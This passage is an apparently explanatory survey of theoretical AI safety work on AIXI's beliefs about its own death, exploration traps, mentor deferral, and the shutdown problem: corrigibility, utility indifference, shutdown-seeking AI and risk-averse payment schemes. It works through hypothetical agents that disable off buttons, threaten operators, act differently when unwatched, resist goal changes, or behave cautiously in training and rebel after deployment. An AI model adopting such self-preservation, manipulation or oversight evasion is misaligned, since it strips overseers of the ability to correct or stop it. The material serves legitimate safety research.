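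On this view, the agent in the table updates correctly, but the information it started with is wrong. An agent may also learn more from accidents it survives. Thomas considers events that are only sometimes fatal, such as volcanic eruptions that end all life with a known probability. Given the number of past eruptions, the probability that all of them were survivable doesn't depend on how often eruptions occur. The observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the true one, as it is for coin tosses.

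Suppose a robot has overheated in 20 of its first 1,000 steps, and its designer has told it that overheating destroys a robot 10% of the time. It should estimate a 2% chance of overheating per step and a 0.2% chance of being destroyed that way, even though it has never been destroyed. If it had to learn the destruction rate from its own history, surviving all 20 incidents would cut the odds of a 10% rate, relative to a rate of zero, to 12% of what they were. The designer has to supply data on how other robots failed, because the robot's own history doesn't contain them.

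### When nobody survives for ever

Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is computable and risky, then for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying at the next step approaches 0 with probability 1. Martin and colleagues limit this result to AIXI because the proof relies on AIXI's simplicity prior.

The proof adds up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin, weighting each history by its true probability. These weights are never higher than the twin's probabilities for the same histories, so the total is below the standard bound for the twin, which is ln 2 times the length, in bits, of the twin's shortest program. Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, its terms must shrink to 0, so AIXI's predictions approach the twin's.

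Martin and colleagues say that this happens regardless of the true risk of death. But if the risk is 1% at every step, the probability of living for ever is 0, so a limit "with probability 1" describes histories that almost surely never occur. The finite total proves nothing in that case either, because step t has a weight of at most 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ and these weights sum to 100, so the total would be finite even for an agent that learned nothing. The bound inside the twin is more informative, because when the risk is the same after every history, the agents still alive at step t have had the same range of experiences as agents in the twin. Very old survivors therefore do expect almost no risk.

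Now suppose the risk at step t is 1/t² from step 2 onwards. Half of all agents then live for ever, and their estimates of the risk approach 0, as does the actual risk. The odds of the risky environment against its twin never fall below half their starting value. More generally, if the risks along a history add up to infinity, the chance of surviving that history is 0. An agent with a positive chance of living for ever is therefore right, in the limit, to expect no danger on the path it takes. The serious errors occur at finite ages, as in the table, and a designer can calculate them for the period the agent is meant to run.

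### The agent that stays away from the cliff

An agent that avoids a danger gets no evidence about it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one of which is always safe while the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. The safe action has no measure loss, so the odds of the risky environment are multiplied by 1 at each step and never change. As Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI can become sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them. (Normalisation can't repair a certain death, since there is no probability left to rescale, so the twin needs some convention for what follows the jump.)

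For example, an agent that earns 0.5 per step may believe that jumping kills it with probability 60% and otherwise leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. If death is worth 0, jumping is worth 0.4, so the agent stays where it is and still believes 60% a million steps later.

Theorem 11 is consistent with this because it covers only the actions the agent takes. AIXI comes to expect to go on living, but it may still believe that other actions would kill it. A designer who checks only the agent's expected risk at the next step could therefore see the same number, close to 0, for an agent that still fears the cliff and for one that no longer does. The two agents differ in the risk they expect after an action they don't plan to take.

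### The anvil problem

So far the agent has had at least one hypothesis in which the fatal action kills it. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, Bensinger argues that AIXI lacks the right kind of hypothesis about its own destruction and so might drop an anvil on its own computer.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive its actions and return percepts. None of them describes AIXI's own reasoning as happening in a machine. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI's hypothesis class also excludes any world that contains an exact AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class. Meulemans and colleagues note that this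 problem arises as soon as AIXI's environment may contain a second AIXI.

According to Bensinger, AIXI can learn everything about its hardware from sensors and still treat that hardware as a tool. It assumes its future actions will follow from its memories, so it won't expect damage to the hardware to corrupt them. If grit on the lens has sometimes spoiled its view, it might even expect a clearer picture after an anvil destroys the camera.

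One reply is that engineers can lower AIXI's reward whenever it approaches a danger, much as pain teaches children to avoid harm. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what its engineers consider dangerous but doesn't protect it from dangers they have overlooked. A small punishment near the edge of a cliff also won't deter an agent that suspects a large reward at the bottom. And if a person delivers the punishments, AIXI may discover that it can approach the edge unpunished when nobody is watching.

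One commenter said that only parental supervision had kept their children from similar mistakes. Bensinger agreed, but in reply to another commenter he distinguished ignorance from bias. A child who has never seen anyone get hurt lacks data, and more data will help. He argues that AIXI's problem is in its prior, which is supposed to be free of such errors.

The imaginary defender also proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its percepts. Bensinger replies that these programs will have too little weight. AIXI's percepts have never stopped before, so a program that reproduces them and then halts when the anvil lands needs an extra rule, which makes it longer than a program that keeps producing percepts.

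Cole Wyeth pointed out in a much later comment that the standard AIXI already considers histories that end, and that an ending can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. AIXI also doesn't need to predict an ending to be deterred. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is deterred just as well by a program that returns black images and a reward of 0 after the anvil falls, whatever AIXI does, and its hypothesis class includes such programs. The disagreement is therefore more about how much weight the useful hypotheses will have before the anvil falls than about what AIXI can represent.

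Partial damage could supply the evidence. Another commenter imagined an AIXI that runs on data-sharing machines in several cities. Each time it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that city, and it can generalise from these losses to the loss of the last machine. Wyeth also reported that Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice. In his view, an agent with a camera can watch its body carry out its decisions and will form a model of its hardware from what it sees, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

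That exception matters because the anvil threatens this part. Suppose engineers heat one of AIXI's chips, and its arm moves right when it chooses left. Under the usual extension of AIXI to actions it would not have chosen, its history contains the action that took effect, "right", followed by an image of the arm moving right. The action and the image match, so AIXI has nothing to explain and learns nothing about the chip. It treats the mistake as if someone else had briefly held the controller.

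A variant of AIXI ignores the recorded actions and recalculates, from the percepts alone, which actions it would have chosen. Its history then contains "left" followed by an image of the arm moving right, a mismatch that occurs only when the chip is hot. A simple explanation has to include the physics of the chip, which also implies that crushing the chip with the anvil would ruin every later action. The variant then avoids the anvil because it would lose reward.

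This idea has a formal basis. If the interference is computable, the variant earns exactly as much under it as AIXI would in an environment with the same interference built in. The variant still can't represent its own reasoning as a physical process, but it can learn that certain conditions interfere with its actions. Engineers have to expose it to mild interference before it encounters the fatal kind, and there is only an informal argument that a real, approximate agent would draw the right conclusion.

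Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct remedy, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its percepts by the same rules. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next percept. A normalised version, however, learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. They rate "reflective AIXI" more highly. It uses a special oracle, and its class includes environments as hard to compute as the agent itself. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

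### Why a guarantee of optimality is fatal

If the jump would in fact lead to a reward of 1 at every step, the agent at the cliff loses half of the available reward forever by not jumping. Theorists who want to rule out such losses require asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to 0 with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to 0 with probability 1.

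Cohen and colleagues prove that this guarantee is dangerous. In their theorem for strong optimality, an event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps coming back to some recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Under one assumption about the true environment, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense, with probability 1. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means that the agent ends up either destroyed or without the means to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act before it could no longer bring about its own destruction. (A chess program never had that ability, so they don't count it as incapacitated.)

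The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible value. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, for example if its rewards alternate between 1 and 0.

The main step in the proof is the "Try Everything" lemma, by which the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The argument is by contradiction:

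1. Suppose the agent jumps off a certain kind of ledge exactly five times and then never again, although it keeps coming to such ledges.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is 1. A computer can recognise the ledge and count the jumps, so this environment is computable too.
3. The agent never makes the sixth jump, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
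4. In the second environment, the best available value at every ledge is 1, because the agent could jump. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same reasoning works for any number of jumps, and Cohen and colleagues extend it by induction from single actions to longer plans. If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. The theorem follows because the lemma requires infinitely many attempts, and the chance of surviving them all is zero. For weak optimality, they prove a similar result about situations that make up a lasting share of the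 agent's time.

This proof doesn't depend on the death value. However bad death is in the true environment, the guarantee also covers environments in which the next jump leads to heaven, and the agent can't rule those out without jumping. If a designer sets a very low death value and then adds an exploration method with this guarantee, the low value no longer protects the agent.

Cohen and colleagues name three Bayesian agents that the result applies to, all of which try everything even where a heaven exists. One uses Thompson sampling. Another, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. The third, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

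The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and such an agent might be useful for a long time before then. It also applies only if the guarantee covers every computable environment. But agents with stronger guarantees in narrower classes of environments aren't necessarily safer. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret over a series of episodes in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they go through a phase of random exploration.

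### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI has no such guarantee, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show this with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, so the probability that action 1 gives 1 from step 0 is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

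Trying action 1 at step 0, and continuing with it only if it gives a reward, is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward is now 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again and will miss the reward if action 1 starts to give one at step 200. By the same calculation, a single failure at step 9 or later ends its exploration.

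For this agent, the death value does affect exploration. Suppose the first attempt might also kill it. The attempt is worth 0.5875 if the agent survives, so the agent accepts a risk of death of up to about 15% when the death value is 0, but at most 0.8% when it is −10. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

The agent's beliefs then have to be good enough for it to know which risks to avoid. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is drawn into them. An agent that doesn't explore can't correct a harmful prior before acting on it.

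### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Someone who already knows the dangers can explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, a Bayesian agent that learns about its environment and about the behaviour of a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward.

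Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, provided its effective horizon stays bounded and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor approaches 0, because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

These results don't make Mentee safe overall. Its exploration is only as dangerous as the mentor, but Mentee could still destroy itself while maximising reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position, so it doesn't help once Mentee is in a trap.

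In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, traps gave a reward of −30 forever, and dispensers gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

Kosoy's delegative agent, whose advisor never enters traps, has a stronger guarantee, but only in settings with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The agent takes its intended action if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still holds about the world and the advisor, because the action must then be safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step and watches what the advisor does. In the puzzle of the two mirror-image environments, one delegation is enough to identify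 the environment, because the advisor takes action a in one and action b in the other.

The agent discards hypotheses once they become very improbable, so it accepts a small risk. Its regret bound includes the full loss from falling into a trap, which Mentee's guarantee does not. Making the agent's time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), 10,000 times as long multiplies the bound on its total regret by 1,000 and the number of delegations by about 10. The designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

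Ebtekar and Cohen's cautious variant of AIXI believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large, and hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Long experience of good rewards makes it less cautious in familiar situations. But its universal prior still gives weight to programs that match the whole past and return −L from the moment a new kind of event occurs, so however long it survives, it stays cautious about things it has never tried.

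They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required, and the bound on how often the agent calls for help out of caution grows in proportion to L. The result covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may never achieve something simple to describe that its mentors can't do themselves.

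## Setting the value of being switched off

Mentee and Kosoy's agent both hand control to a person when they calculate that doing so is better. People may also want to take control away from an agent, and the simplest way is to switch it off. If nobody switches it on again, it receives no more percepts, so shutdown is a form of death whose value the designer can choose. But unlike falling off a cliff, being switched off depends on what people decide, and the agent may be able to influence them or tamper with the off button.

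Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounted value of continuing is 50. There is a 10% chance that its operator is about to press the button. The agent can give up some reward to either disable the button or press it itself.

| Value of shutdown | Most it would pay to disable the button | Most it would pay to press it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | nothing |
| 50 | nothing | nothing |
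| 60 | nothing | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the agent can remove a 10% chance of losing 50 by disabling the button. If shutdown is worth 60, the agent can turn a 10% chance of gaining 10 into a certainty by pressing the button itself.

With a discount factor of 0.999, continuing is worth 500, and the agent would give up as much as 50 in value to disable a button that leads to 0. *The Shutdown Problem* proves more generally that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. A long horizon therefore protects an agent from slow deaths but also gives it a stronger reason to interfere with its operator.

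### Shutdown worth less than continuing

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds the same behaviour into any agents it creates, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that ordinary reward maximisation can't guarantee all of this. The agent in the proof is Bayes-optimal and observes only part of its finite environment. The action OFF leads from any state to a death state with a reward of 0, so the agent doesn't choose it if some other action has a value above 0. If all other rewards are negative, as in Theorem 8, the agent chooses OFF.

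OFF is the agent's own action here, so this step shows only that the agent won't switch itself off. To stop someone else from switching it off, the agent also needs a way to interfere that loses less reward than the shutdown would. In the full proposition, the agent is also tempted by an action that permanently replaces all rewards with a higher constant, and by catastrophic states to which the reward function mistakenly assigns positive reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of this kind.

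The proposed remedy rewards deference separately and gives it more weight than the task. In a one-step version, the assistant scores +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Further terms reward keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding side effects, and the task has the smallest weight. The weights are far enough apart that the assistant never gains by giving up deference for the other terms. The assistant still maximizes a single weighted sum, so it defers because waiting scores higher than acting.

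This is harder to achieve over many steps, because a larger weight on deference also increases the future rewards that could lead the agent to break the rule now. Nayebi notes that raising this weight is enough only if the discount factor is below 1/2, which gives a 1% horizon of at most 7 steps. More patient agents also need a limit on the size of their rewards.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is by keeping an environment fixed and changing which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states and stay there forever, and one of them is shutdown. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so the best policy avoids it in the other 18. With 999 alternatives, shutdown would be the best destination in only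 one out of every thousand assignments.

Turner proves that, for any reward function and any terminal state, at least as many reassignments of its rewards among states favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in that terminal state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

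The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and to policies that maximise average reward over an endless run. A separate chapter extends the main conclusions to agents that don't act optimally. The count reassigns the reward of shutdown along with all the others, so the theorem describes what tends to happen when nobody has chosen that reward deliberately. If a designer fixes it at 0 and makes every other reward negative, shutdown is the best destination in every case.

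*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the related argument that agents will resist shutdown because survival helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, and survival can help with one without helping with the whole set. For example, an assistant that wants to finish a report and also to respect its user's wishes may do better overall by stopping. The argument needs even stronger assumptions if resistance would cause an existential catastrophe, because that would set back many of the agent's goals.

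Agents can also learn to avoid an ending that has only minor consequences. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions an experiment in which agents received reward for encountering unfamiliar things in video games. Dying only sent them back to the start, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar.

### Making the two values equal

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no such reason.

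Soares and colleagues develop this idea for an off button. Their agent has a normal utility function, U, and switches to a shutdown utility function, S, when someone presses the button. To make it indifferent, the designer adds a compensation term, which *Utility indifference*, a wiki article on the method, defines as

θ = (best expected value of U) − (best expected value of S)

If continuing is worth 50 and shutdown 0, θ is 50. After a press the agent gets 0 + 50, the same as without a press, so it won't give up any reward to prevent or cause one. Truncation had the same effect on the robot policy that had learned to avoid human interventions.

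The button press may itself carry information. Suppose the operator presses the button mainly when the agent's hardware is failing, and an agent with failing hardware can expect a utility of only 20 from continuing. Compensation of 50 would then be 30 too high. *Indifference utility functions* avoids this by setting the compensation to the difference in expected utility between two cases where someone has pressed the button, one where the agent's goal changes as planned and one where the change fails. In this example, the compensation is 20.

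The main difficulty is that the values have to match exactly. Suppose that disabling or pressing the button takes 0.05 from the agent's reward, and that the chance of a press is still 10%. If the compensation is too low by an amount e, disabling the button gains the agent 0.1e, so it does so once e exceeds 0.5. If the compensation is too high by e, pressing the button gains it 0.9e, so it does so once e exceeds about 0.056. Compensation that is just over 1% too low, or little more than 0.1% too high, is therefore enough to make this agent interfere with the button. If interfering took nothing from its reward, any error would be enough.

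Errors in the agent's beliefs cancel out if it calculates θ from those same beliefs. The danger comes from a θ that somebody else estimated, that the agent can only approximate, or that was calculated before the agent learned something new. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 has 500 at stake instead of 50, so the same percentage error gives it ten times the incentive.

Even an exact θ can cause trouble, because the formula subtracts the best expected value of S, which makes θ larger when shutdown is going to go badly. According to the wiki article, researchers now consider this version flawed because the subtraction lets an agent profit from making one of its own goals harder to achieve.

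An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain its off button. If the button is about to fail and repairing it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.01, the agent lets it fail, because a working button doesn't increase its expected reward. For the same reason, it may build other agents without off buttons. When *Corrigibility* appeared in 2015, no proposal met all the requirements it set out.

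### Shutdown worth more than continuing

A designer can make shutdown the more valuable outcome without balancing anything precisely. Martin and colleagues suggest doing this through the choice of reward range. If all rewards are below 0, a universal agent values death above survival but may be unable to die. Until it can, it does its task well, because good work might earn −0.1 per step and bad work −1. Once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it does so rather than improve itself further.

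They call this a tripwire. An ordinary tripwire needs an explicit condition, such as a limit on the agent's access to computers, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may get around it. Here nobody has to specify, check or enforce a condition, because the agent prefers to set off the tripwire.

Martin and colleagues describe the idea as tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. They write that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. All deaths are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer a quiet shutdown to an explosion that also kills its operators, and it can't be penalised afterwards. It may also try to make sure that nobody revives it. If each step of existence is worth -0.5 to the agent and its discount factor is 0.99, removing a 1% chance of revival is worth about 0.5, as much as avoiding one step of life.

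In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI a single final goal, to be shut down, and placing obstacles in its way. For example, the designers could keep the off button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open it once the AI has completed certain tasks. The AI then has a reason to do the tasks as long as it can't break the lock. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which also warns the designers that it had acquired this ability.

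Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computer usage below some threshold. As a goal, shutdown also gives an AI less reason to keep going after it has succeeded. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has, so it may keep making and counting them indefinitely. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking, though it might take precautions beforehand, such as disabling anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson expect a straightforward attempt to be more reliable, since people would resist the precautions.

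The designer has to define the goal carefully. If the AI learns to value pressing the button more than being off, it may disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. If it regards all its copies as parts of itself, it may try to destroy them too, causing great harm to everyone else.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way for the goal to go wrong. Suppose shutdown is worth 1, but the AI has also come to value steps towards shutdown at 0.05 each. With a discount factor of 0.99, preparing forever is worth 5, so the small rewards act as an alive bonus and the AI stays on.

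### When the agent provokes its own shutdown

Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that values shutdown will manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by deceiving them or by behaving so badly that they have no choice. Goldstein and Robinson divide this objection into two parts. The manipulation could do harm, or people could switch the AI off so often that it is of little use.

For example, suppose that shutdown is worth 1 when it happens, the discount factor is 0.99, and completing a task guarantees shutdown after 20 steps. The task is then worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the AI threatens its operators instead, they switch it off after two steps with 90% probability, and otherwise they never do. Making the threat is worth 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88, so the AI threatens them.

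Goldstein and Robinson reply that the environment needs adjusting, and that an AI with this goal lets its designers fail safely and try again. If an AI that should produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers can make that strategy less rewarding in the next version. One method is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, and later switches it off completely. In the example, a delay of 8 steps lowers the value of making threats to 0.81, and the AI does its task.

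The reply works less well for patient agents. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9999, threats are certain to succeed, and the AI thinks there is only a 95% probability that its operators will keep their promise to switch it off after the task. The slow shutdown would then have to last at least 531 steps. Trying again also works only if the first failure is mild. That is plausible for disturbing pictures, but an AI that can attack a power grid may do irreparable damage the first time it tries to get attention.

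Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs to test their methods and then deploy AIs with other goals. This removes the problem of manipulation after deployment, but also the tripwire. They also acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and an ordinary task its secondary goal. The AI starts in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off button just outside, and a much stronger enclosure surrounds both. An AI with any dangerous ability should be able to reach the button but not escape the stronger enclosure. An AI that can't reach the button works on the task instead.

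This arrangement raises problems of timing. The AI may waste effort looking for a way out, although Conitzer thinks designers can ensure that giving up soon becomes the better option. It may delay its shutdown to finish the task, particularly if its training has taught it to complete every goal it receives. Or it may find a way out only after years of work, when people have come to depend on it. To prevent such late escapes, the puzzles that guard the button should be ones the AI solves immediately or never.

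Conitzer also says that a proof of safety would require strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must be enough to reach the button, and developers must test an AI with abilities between the two before building anything stronger. That AI must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop. If all of this holds, nobody ever builds the dangerous AI. The value assigned to shutdown helps only with getting the AI to press the button.

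### Risk aversion and the safe alternative

A designer can also leave shutdown as a bad outcome for the agent and make cooperating more attractive than a gamble that risks shutdown. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs to cooperate and training them so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. A misaligned AI that rebelled and failed would lose its future payments, and people would probably modify it or shut it down.

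Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and ends up with nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it from trying. Forethought recommends a concave utility function instead, one that rises ever more slowly with wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 0.01 per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth just under 1. Failure is still worth 0, but $394 is now worth nearly as much as complete success. By the break-even formula, an AI that is sure of receiving $394 therefore refuses any rebellion with more than about a 2% risk of failure.

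The AI may doubt that people will pay. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will, cooperating for $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.5, slightly better than rebelling. If it thinks the chance is 90%, $82 is enough. Wealth that it would keep even after a failed rebellion doesn't affect the choice, because it shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor. Forethought calculates that payments of about 10 cents a day are worth $394 today if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year.

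No payment works if the AI is at least as confident of winning as it is of being paid. With a 51% chance of each, cooperating is always worth slightly less than trying to win, however large the offer. Forethought accepts that deals with extremely powerful AIs may not be possible for this reason, and hopes to make deals with less powerful ones first, including deals to reveal their misalignment or to help with safety research.

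The designer can also make the AI too cautious. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but at α = 0.1 it steals, because $10 is worth 0.63 to it and theft is much more likely to succeed. The designer has more room to err towards too little caution. At α = 0.000001, the AI needs an offer of about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable labour.

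One objection is that payments could finance a rebellion. Forethought answers that the sums are small compared with the power such AIs will probably have anyway, and that people can shut down any AI that spends its money suspiciously. Outsiders might also try to bribe the AI. But if it thinks they have a 50% chance of keeping their promise and its employer has a 51% chance, even their offer of the whole universe is worth no more to it than $394 from its employer.

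A harder problem arises if the AI is also risk-averse about something like human welfare. It may then refuse a useful instruction because of a tiny risk of catastrophe, or rebel to prevent one. Forethought replies that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and that its wages allow it to do some good even if one occurs. If it expects to receive and spend its wages in half of all catastrophes, it will obey an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to about 2. If it expects to do so in 90% of them, the factor is 10. But an instruction might raise a very low risk a thousandfold, and the AI would then have to be more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its wages in a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

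A sophisticated AI might also decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought agrees that the preference looks unwise but sees no inconsistency that would push the AI to give it up. The AI still maximises expected utility, so it satisfies continuity and the other standard axioms, and nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Repeating the gamble many times also doesn't make it more attractive to this AI, though it can for other risk-averse agents.

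The greatest uncertainty is whether training would produce this utility function. Developers can offer an AI real gambles for small sums, but they can't safely offer it a chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. In its first experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes. An AI that already wanted vast resources could also make cautious choices throughout training and rebel after deployment. Forethought hopes to prevent this by teaching risk aversion early, before the AI understands its situation well enough to pretend.
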